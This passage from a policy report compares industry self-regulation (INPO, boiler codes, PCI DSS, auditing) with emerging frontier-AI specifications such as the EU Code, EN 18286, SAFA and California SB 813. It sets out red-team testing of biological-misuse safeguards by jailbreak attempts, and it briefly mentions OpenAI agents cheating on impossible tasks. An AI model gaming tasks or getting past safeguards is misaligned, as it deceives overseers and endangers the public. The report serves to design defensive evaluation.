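INPO originally sent its written evaluations to the whole industry. The wording became so tactful that the reports hid how bad some plants were, and INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Its chief executive later said this made discussions more candid. This is evidence against making AI audits public. But confidentiality carried less risk at INPO than it would at an AI company, because rival executives still saw the grades and the NRC still made its own inspections.

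The best-known use of this pressure was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO found that managers would not enforce proper standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. Its president wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met him in private, but the next evaluation was still poor. INPO then formed a panel from the industry, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and safety and reliability improved. The NRC had also put pressure on the owner by ordering the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

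Insurers add to the pressure. In 1980, Lee expected that utilities would eventually need INPO's certification to buy insurance against the cost of replacement power after an accident. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

INPO does not meet this report's definition of a third party, because the utilities it inspects control it. The founders considered appointing directors from outside the industry but feared that utilities would not accept their authority, so chief executives filled the board and outside experts joined an advisory council. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that his agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

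#### Did INPO make reactors safer?

The evidence of improvement is better for nuclear power than for the other three industries. INPO's own figures show that significant events fell from 1.64 per reactor in 1981 to 0.53 in 1985, and emergency shutdowns from 6 in 1980 to 3.5 in 1984. The share of time that reactors were available barely rose, from 59.9 per cent in 1980 to 60.7 per cent in 1985. But American reactors' output rose from less than half of the maximum possible in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010.

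Taylor and Wolak also cite a 1996 statistical study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after the accident, most of all at the plants where it had been highest. This is consistent with INPO pressing the weakest operators, though the worst performers in any group also tend to improve somewhat by chance. The NRC also changed its oversight, larger companies bought up plants and ran them in a uniform way, and new pricing schemes and electricity markets rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. INPO probably helped, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from the effects of these other changes.

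#### Why it is hard to copy

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, noted in a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, that utilities had been through the same crisis, competed little because they served different regions, used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. Frontier developers differ on every point. They are also racing to release products, and they face different rules in California and the European Union, whereas the utilities shared one national safety regulator.

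Financial incentives also affect safety. When regulators set a utility's prices, it had little to gain from running a reactor in doubtful condition. Taylor and Wolak warn that electricity markets weaken this protection. During a shortage in Texas in 2011, a reactor that costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run could sell power for as much as $3,000 per megawatt-hour, which gave its owner a strong reason to delay a safety shutdown. An AI developer that expects to win customers by releasing a model first faces a similar incentive much of the time.

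The utilities also believed that one company's accident would hurt them all. A Detroit Edison executive said at the time that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak think this fear was realistic because a country can replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, whereas governments regard banks as too important to close. If governments come to see frontier AI as they see banks, its developers will have less reason to police one another.

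Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. The NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If the newcomers stay out, the government could be reducing its own inspections while INPO's coverage becomes less complete.

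### The four cases compared

| | Boilers | Payment cards | Accounting and auditing | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules before | Builders and owners | Each card brand separately | Boards of the accounting profession | Each utility, on top of NRC requirements |
| What triggered the change | Thousands of explosions, then Brockton in 1905 | Fraud, data breaches and duplicate programmes | Distrust of the profession's board before 1973; Enron and other scandals before 2002 | Three Mile Island in 1979 |
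| Who wrote the new text | An ASME committee | Visa and Mastercard, then a council of five brands | FASB for accounts; PCAOB for audits | INPO, with help from utilities |
| Who inspects | Insurers and public inspectors | Assessors certified by the council | Audit firms check companies; PCAOB checks audit firms | INPO teams that include staff from other utilities |
| What makes it binding | State and local law | Contracts with the card brands | Securities law | Pressure from peers and insurers, with the NRC behind them |
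| How long it took | Ten years from Brockton to the first code | Five years, 2001 to 2006 | FASB in 1973; PCAOB 29 years later | Nine months to found INPO, several years to build it up |
| Evidence of improvement | Catastrophic failures became rare; causes mixed | Less duplication; effect on breaches unclear | Hard to observe | Fewer outages and significant events; causes mixed |

### Does change require a disaster?

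An industry can accept outside rules without first suffering a disaster. O'Reilly's *Welcome to the PCI DSS* recounts that the card brands had been seeing breaches since the late 1990s, but no single catastrophe led them to merge their programmes into PCI DSS. Worldpay attributes the merger to a run of breaches and fraud losses, and to merchants' difficulty in following several sets of rules at once. The FASB also replaced its predecessor without an event comparable to Three Mile Island.

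A disaster isn't enough to make an industry replace company-written rules, either. Thousands of boilers exploded before American engineers wrote a common code. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill urged the oil industry to police itself in addition to government enforcement, with INPO as a model. But according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil industry had many more companies and sites than nuclear power's 26 utilities and 66 sites, and its executives worried about exposing proprietary techniques. Five years after the explosion, Ellis still listed oil and gas exploration among the industries that had "explored the possibility".

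The cases better support a weaker version of the claim, that a disaster seems to have mattered most when companies had to accept an authority they would otherwise have resisted. People had already suffered real losses in all of the cases. Auditors kept control of their standards through more than two decades of official concern, then lost it within a year of Enron's collapse. The card brands could impose rules on merchants without a disaster because they already controlled the payment networks that merchants depended on.

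Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to build trusted outside institutions before the first disaster. The payment-card case suggests this is possible, but only if someone who bears the losses can also set the terms. Frontier AI has already had incidents on roughly the scale of a serious card breach, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Visa could tell a shop how to protect its data, but Hugging Face had no such power over how OpenAI tested its agents.

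## Turning shared practice into testable requirements, and revising them

Even a body with Visa-like power over AI developers would need requirements precise enough to enforce, and most safety frameworks are too vague for that. A specification has to define words such as "robust" before the audit starts. Otherwise, the auditor and the company will have to negotiate their meaning in every audit.

### The parts of a specification

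A usable specification has nine parts. The examples in the table come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers developers of the most capable models and is the closest existing text to an outside specification for them.

| Part | What it settles | What the EU Code has |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which companies, models and versions the text covers | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", including versions with few or no safeguards |
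| Risk threshold | When a model is dangerous enough for a requirement to apply | Measurable tiers, which each company defines |
| Required outcome | What must be true once the requirement applies | For example, no unauthorised copying of model weights to devices the company does not manage |
| Test method | How the tester finds out | Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers |
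| Evidence | Which records the company keeps, and for how long | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards, for at least ten years after release |
| Pass/fail rule | Which results count as a pass | No common rule; each company justifies why the risk is acceptable |
| Exceptions | When a company may depart from the text | For example, it may go without outside testers if it searches early and finds none who qualify |
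| Reporting | Who learns what, and when | For example, a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days |
| Version | Which edition applied at the time | Version numbers, dates and changelogs for company frameworks and model reports |

A threshold determines whether a company has to act. If it does, a pass/fail rule determines whether it has done enough. Anthropic's policy, for example, has thresholds but no pass/fail rule for its "strong argument".

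Laws offer some numbers for thresholds, but an auditor could not use them directly because they describe harm that has already happened. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier AI bills in several US states and finds that they define a catastrophe by deaths, with cut-offs between 50 and 100, and by damage above $1 billion. A specification has to translate these figures into something a tester can measure beforehand, such as how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work.

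### Outcomes or instructions

An outcome-based requirement sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it, while a prescriptive requirement specifies the method. The EU Code uses both for stored model weights. The required outcome is that nobody gains unauthorised access to the weights, and the prescribed method is to encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip.

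Instructions are easier to audit. Two auditors who inspect the same encryption settings will nearly always agree, and a small developer knows what to buy. But a company can follow the instruction and still lose the weights through an employee with access to an unencrypted copy. Instructions also go out of date, and a company that has found a better method may have to keep using the old one to pass the audit.

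Outcome-based requirements last longer and leave room for better methods. The EU Code recognises this by treating more efficient ways of achieving equal or better safety as progress that other companies should consider adopting. However, an auditor can't directly observe that nobody is able to steal the weights. The auditor has to judge whether the company's defences are good enough, and knows less about them than the company does. CSIS notes that industry prefers flexible frameworks, which let companies base decisions on their own products and business models.

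The Code's rules on security combine the two approaches. The Code lists a measure for each security objective. A company that departs from the measure must meet the objective another way and justify the substitute in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. This seems a good design, because the auditor has something definite to check and the company can still improve on it. How well it works depends on whether anyone outside the company examines the justification. The Code is much looser about safeguards against misuse. It gives examples, such as filtering training data and restricting early access, but makes none of them the default.

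Prescribing how testers run and record a test makes more sense than prescribing the safeguard itself. Developers should be free to use a better filter if they invent one, but there is no comparable reason to let them discard the test logs.

### One clause, rewritten

Suppose a company promises "safeguards adequate to the risk". The EU Code is only slightly more precise, requiring safeguards to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The invented clause below shows how an outside body could rewrite the promise for one danger, a public model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

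- Scope: every version of the model that anyone outside the company can use, including versions with weaker filters for particular customers.
- Threshold: the requirement applies if novices using an unfiltered version complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in for pathogen work as novices using only the internet. It also applies if the developer has not run this trial.
- Outcome: a member of the public who makes 100 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting a usable answer to any question on a protected list.
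- Method: two outside teams attack the released version for 20 working days each. The auditor then uses their best techniques in 6,000 attempts on questions the developer has never seen. Experts grade the answers without knowing which technique produced them.
- Evidence: the developer keeps the exact model version and filter settings, and the auditor keeps every attempt and grade, for ten years.
- Decision rule: a single usable answer is a fail, and none in 6,000 attempts is a pass. If the auditor cannot complete the test, the result is "not determined" and the developer may not release the model.
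- Exceptions: named researchers may use an unfiltered version for up to six months if the developer records who they are and why they need it.
- Reporting: within 30 working days, the auditor publishes the result, the effort spent and the effect of any redactions.
- Version: 1.0, which expires after six months.

The figure of 6,000 follows from the required outcome. If none of n attempts succeeds, the highest success rate p that is still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the solution to

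(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is roughly p = 3/n. After 6,000 failed attempts, p is about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. A person who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

which for 100 attempts is just under 5 per cent. A single usable answer in the test would raise this upper limit to nearly 8 per cent, so the safeguards would fail.

A test of 300 attempts would be far too small. If all 300 failed, the success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent per attempt. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through.

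The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those of a real attacker, and neither assumption holds well. Attackers learn from failure, and one good jailbreak can get the model to answer hundreds of questions. If the teams bring the auditor only three techniques, 6,000 attempts provide much less information than 6,000 independent ones would. Someone may also publish a technique the following week that neither team thought of. A pass therefore means that these teams, with this much effort, found no way past the safeguards.

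### Which numbers have evidence behind them

Today's methods support some parts of this clause well. Testers can prove that a safeguard fails, record the settings they used, keep their questions private, grade answers blind, and use kappa to measure how well two graders agree. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the metrics themselves and protect their criteria against gaming, which is why testers use questions the developer has never seen.

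The threshold has weaker support. Researchers can run trials with novices, as Anthropic has done, but the participants work on harmless stand-ins for pathogens. Nobody knows exactly how success with a stand-in relates to success with a real one. "Twice as many steps" is therefore a guess, and 1.5 or three times as many would be as easy to defend.

The 100 attempts, the 5 per cent and the six months are also conventions. The 20 working days come from the EU Code, which describes that period as appropriate for most evaluations but does not explain how the drafters chose it. The Code's glossary similarly defines the non-state outside attackers that a company must consider in its security planning as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Although no experiment could show that €1 million is the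 right amount, an auditor can assemble a team of that size, and two companies that face the same team can compare their results.

An arbitrary threshold can do harm if people forget that it is arbitrary and fail to update it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The experts who led drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, so it might no longer single out the most advanced ones. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and explore others based on what models can do.

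The largest gap is in how much risk is acceptable. Better experiments could show how often a safeguard fails, but not whether a 5 per cent chance of a persistent user getting past it is too high.

### What the EU Code demands and what it leaves open

The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the chapter's drafting. The final text lists nine, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They spent nine months on it and took several rounds of comments from developers, civil society groups and other experts, but developers did not control the text. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) focused on simplifying the structure and adding essential details. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers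 to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter contains ten commitments. A company writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses its model's risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If not, it must add protections and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Other commitments cover security, reports to the AI Office, responsibilities within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

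The Code is firmer than company frameworks in several places. Every signatory must assess the same four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own table of thresholds leaves out cyberattacks and manipulation, which it could not do in this assessment. Each report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, so the AI Office sees more than the examples the company picked. After a model's release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. A company normally cannot delay publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

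However, each company still sets most of the criteria that would decide a close case. Under the European Commission's text, a company chooses its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin that is "appropriate" to the risk. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions while both following the Code.

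The glossary doesn't close this gap. It defines "appropriate" partly by reference to best practice, and best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so developers as a group still have considerable influence over what counts as appropriate. The definition also allows for methods that go beyond best practice, and companies will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, but someone has to decide what the state of the art is. If auditors and governments recorded how they settled such questions, as the cycle of repeated audits would require, they could gradually give these terms a meaning independent of developers' habits.

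The Code also has companies review their frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model. This combines what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review and a compliance review, but the company does it itself. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

### Standards for managing a company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk reviews and internal checks it uses to run its work. A certificate can show that a company has a process for assessing risk and improves it over time. It provides little evidence about whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon, because the standard contains no test or threshold for that.

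According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act either, because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the law requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, and the work went to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

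JTC 21 is writing these standards for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems for hiring staff or assessing credit. The Code covers general-purpose models. Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, so the authorities have to prove that a company following it has broken the law.

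The committee's first result is EN 18286, a standard on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it is the first harmonised standard to support the AI Act and covers the quality management duties of companies that provide high-risk AI systems. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes its requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving a quality management system. EVS, the Estonian standards body, calls it one of the first parts of a larger set that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

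AIUC-1, from the AI Underwriting Company, is for businesses that sell or use AI agents. It is closer to product certification than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it covers how an agent behaves as well as how the company manages it. That is useful to a business buying a customer-service agent. But developers decide to train a more capable model, or to use one only inside the laboratory, long before there is a product to certify.

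| Text | Who it is for | Company management | Danger of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Covers it | Covers it, but leaves thresholds and acceptable risk to the company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Main subject | Only through the company's own risk process |
| EN 18286 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Main subject | Not its purpose |
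| JTC 21's other requested standards | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Partly, for example through record-keeping | Mostly about the safety of a particular system |
| AIUC-1 | Businesses that sell or use AI agents | Partly | Mostly about the agent as a product |

A frontier developer could hold certificates for both management standards and still release a dangerous model, as long as it had followed and documented its procedures. The standards are still useful, because a company that can't find its test records can hardly prove that its safeguards work. A frontier specification could reasonably build on them, but it would need to add thresholds and tests.

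### How long standards take

EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN and CENELEC had set up JTC 21, the committee that drafted it, more than five years earlier, but the drafting took less time than that because the committee had other work and the AI Act did not become law until 2024. The last stages alone took about a year. In late October 2025 the draft was a few weeks from public consultation. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

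adamleonsmith, a newsletter on AI standards, attributes JTC 21's delays to the complexity of the work, the effort of building consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered. The delays had consequences. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that EU lawmakers cited late standards as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

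CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan to speed up the work with a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. The two bodies also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. They would then save the comments for the next version, which JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately after publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more transparency in how these standards are made.

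Smaller groups can work faster. The experts behind the EU Code finished in nine months, while ASME's committee spent about four years on the first boiler code. A company revising its own policy can be faster still, because it does not need outside agreement.

### Four-month doubling

UK AISI in May 2026 and Anthropic in June both estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. Researchers measure this length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend continued, the length would grow over t months by a factor of

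2^(t/4)

The table applies this formula to several drafting and revision periods, with a slower doubling time for comparison. It illustrates how quickly a text could fall behind and is not a forecast.

| Period | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, the drafting time of the EU Code | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 1 year, roughly the last stages of EN 18286 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
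| 2 years, the longest planned interval between reviews of the EU Code | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold |

METR, whose measurements underlie much of this work, warned in May that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Starting from 16 hours, an 8-fold increase would mean tasks of 128 hours, or about three working weeks, and a 512-fold increase would mean about four years of full-time work. METR has no tasks that could confirm either figure, and the trend could slow well before models reach either length. Danger also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to task length, since a model that can work for twice as long may not be twice as useful to an attacker.

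Even the slower column is a problem for a specification that lists particular tests. If a test's hardest task takes a person a day, a model that can do a week's work will probably complete every task. The test would still show that the model is capable, but could no longer distinguish the model from a far more capable successor.

### Keeping the text current

Drafters could keep up by revising different parts of a specification at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, with periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The drafters could keep the scope, required outcomes and record-keeping rules in a main text that they revise every two years, and put test methods in an annex that they revise every six months. NIST similarly moved test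 methods into an appendix of its draft standard.

Each edition needs a date, and each audit report should name the edition the auditor used. Otherwise a developer that passed an easy test in January could appear equal to one that passed a harder test in July. When a method changes, auditors should run the old and new versions on the same model at least once, much as METR retested models after changing its tasks.

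An expiry date forces the drafters to act, but the old method may lapse before a new one is ready. One solution is to let auditors use an expired test to fail a model but not to pass it. If a two-year-old jailbreak still works, the safeguard is weak, but if it no longer works, the auditor has learned very little about current attacks. Developers would then have a reason to help the drafters finish on time, because they could not get a pass without a current test.

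An interim bulletin, a short amendment that takes effect before the next edition, can address problems that can't wait six months. The chairs and vice-chairs of the EU Code asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and, in rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect at once. In its *General FAQ* on the Code, the European Commission promises a review at least every two years and allows the AI Office to issue guidance in between. But signatories are invited to sign each updated text and can withdraw at any time, so a developer that dislikes a stricter edition could decline to sign it.

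Incidents should also lead to revisions. The EU Code requires a company to submit its first report within two days if its model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The company must investigate the causes and may have to reassess its own framework. The chapter does not require a review of the Code itself after an incident, although the AI Office may start one in response to new risks or experience.

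Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, every evaluator could have received a bulletin with instructions to monitor communication between agents and to remove or label impossible tasks, which had led OpenAI's agents to cheat. Full guidance on containing large groups of agents would take much longer.

Fast revision also makes it easier to weaken a rule. The drafters could limit this by allowing bulletins only to tighten requirements, and requiring a full revision with public comment to loosen them. Some errors would then last longer, such as a badly worded rule that blocks a harmless product, but a developer could not use an emergency procedure to lower the standard just before a release.

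### Does early standardisation fix bad methods?

Critics of early standards have a good case. Once a test is official, companies build tools around it, auditors train on it and laws may refer to it, so replacing it costs money even after people know it is poor. The AI Act's computing threshold, for example, could stay in force after it stops serving its purpose. CEN-CENELEC's decision to hold comments for the next version creates a related problem, because the published standard could contain defects that reviewers have already pointed out.

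But developers can use bad methods even without a written specification. They already run their own tests and decide what counts as a pass, and outsiders often can't see enough to tell whether the method is poor. A common method can be wrong for everyone at once, which is a real drawback, but more people can notice and correct the error.

Standardising too early is also much riskier for some parts than for others. Drafters could already write rules on keeping logs, naming the model version and reporting the effort spent, because these would be useful under almost any future test method. They could also require a minimum level of elicitation, as long as auditors remained free to try harder. The pass mark is the riskiest part to fix early, because it combines uncertain measurements with a judgement about acceptable harm.

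Drafters could therefore start with a trial year in which auditors run the common test and publish the results without declaring a pass or a fail. INPO's first "pilot" evaluations served a similar purpose. Results from several developers would show how far auditors disagree, how much scores change with effort and whether a proposed pass mark would fail everyone or no one. During that year, however, developers would decide for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough to release a model. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, models at the end of the trial would be able to complete tasks eight times as long as those at the start.

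## Who would write and own the specification

At the end of such a trial year, someone would have to choose a pass mark, and developers have a lot to gain or lose from that choice. The specification could come from a body that developers set up together, an open project that anyone can contribute to, or a government. All three options had backers by late 2026.

A specification is third-party only if the developers subject to it do not control the body that writes and revises it. There are several ways to control a specification's text. Independent experts may write a draft that a board of company representatives then votes on. A company that pays most of the body's budget may get its way without a vote. Membership rules can keep a rival out, and a regulator may be able to overrule everyone.

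### A body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to back it, as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation (an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate specialists and enough computing power for large-scale testing.

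FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join it. FINRA writes rules for its members, sends examiners to inspect them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It gets most of its money from members' fees, but people from outside the industry hold more seats on its board than people from inside it. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can amend the rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

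Brokers therefore pay for FINRA but don't have final say over its rules. This arrangement doesn't guarantee good supervision. In 2009, after the Madoff and Stanford frauds, a committee of FINRA's board found that its examiners had missed opportunities to investigate Stanford's firm.

#### The plan for SAFA

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. The published details date from September, and the plan may have changed since.

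The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

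SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and certify auditors. It would also decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. These tasks cover much of what a specification has to settle, including its scope. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, the federal testing centre. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources.

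SAFA would lack the features that limit members' power in FINRA. No law would make a developer join, and no public agency would approve the rules or hear appeals. The founders had not said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules, nor had they decided who could become a member.

李 reports that the working group's candidates for the top posts included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. These people could give SAFA credibility, but Barnes and Christiano illustrate how few specialists are free of ties to the field. Barnes would be advising a body that certifies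 auditors while METR evaluates the founders' models.

Under the reported plan, SAFA's founders would control its text jointly, though not individually, much as utilities control INPO, so it would not be a third-party specification for them. Meta or a small developer of open models would instead have its rules written by competitors. Merchants similarly follow rules written by the card brands, although Visa does not compete with them. SAFA could become a third-party author if outsiders held most of the votes, the founders could not withdraw their money over an unwelcome rule, and a public agency could send rules back.

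SAFA might acquire some legal weight even without government backing. California already requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the three leading developers agreed on a text, they could plausibly claim that it represented industry-consensus best practices, and other companies would then have a legal reason to address it in their frameworks.

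#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord does not set criteria for the audit, so a company could hire an auditor to check only whether it had followed its own framework. The accord therefore does little to change who writes the rules, which may help explain why Meta, which opposes common standards, could sign.

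### An open specification

Software engineers often write shared rules in public. They publish a draft, let anyone propose changes, and release the result under a licence that lets everyone use it. The Appia Foundation at the Linux Foundation takes this approach. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit, funded largely by technology companies, that provides a legal home for shared software and specifications. In its larger projects, the companies that pay the highest fees usually get seats on a governing board that controls the budget, while a technical committee of contributors decides what goes into the text.

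Texts from this system can become official standards. SPDX, a format for listing a piece of software's components, became an international standard in 2021 after more than a decade of work. Frontier developers have also handed over their own specifications. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, to a new foundation at the Linux Foundation. But companies have a good reason to share that kind of specification, because they benefit when their products work with everyone else's. A safety specification would sometimes stop its contributors from releasing a product, so they may be less willing to support a strict draft.

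An open process deals well with the fear of exclusion, because a university researcher or a small developer can read each draft, object in public and see who made each change. Outsiders can also find errors that a closed committee would miss. The drafters could still keep dangerous test questions private and publish only the method.

Everyone could comment, but some would have more influence than others. A frontier developer can assign ten engineers to a drafting group for a year, which a consumer group could not afford. A few companies also hold much of the knowledge the drafters need. Whether Appia could produce a third-party specification therefore depends on its rules for approving an edition. It would help to cap the number of votes from any one company, require support from evaluators and other outsiders, and prevent large funders from changing the charter alone.

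An open licence also usually lets anyone publish a modified version. This protects users if the original drafters neglect the text or let one company take it over, but a developer could also write a weaker version and claim to meet it. Auditors, customers and regulators would therefore have to name the version they accept. Like the first boiler code, an open specification would bind nobody until a law or a contract referred to it.

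### California's Senate Bill 813

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for removing them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

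The state agency chooses the auditors, and its criteria apply to them rather than to AI models. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

Earlier versions of the bill gave outside bodies or the state more authority over the content. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the changes. In 2025 the bill would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in court. By the summer of 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write the standards itself.

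The commission would have had seven members. Two would have come from AI businesses, one large and one small, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. The others would have been an AI safety researcher, an accountant, representatives of civil society and workers, and the attorney general or a deputy. The commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for developers that wanted to show they did more. It could reasonably be called a third-party author, since only two of its seats were reserved for industry.

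Legislators removed the commission in August. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the final bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 on 30 August and no senator voted against it, although seven had opposed an earlier version in January. The weaker text was probably easier to support, but the attack on Hugging Face had also happened since January, so the votes do not show which mattered more.

The signed law requires an IVO to be independent of the companies it assesses, so its method would be third-party in form. But the law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the system as voluntary. The law also allows many methods, so a developer can pick the one it expects to pass even if it controls none of them.

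Two parts of the law could make the IVOs' methods more alike. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its methods, which would let others compare them. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after the state designates the IVO. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports would be due in 2029 at the earliest, though Newsom has told it to move faster.

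### The state as author

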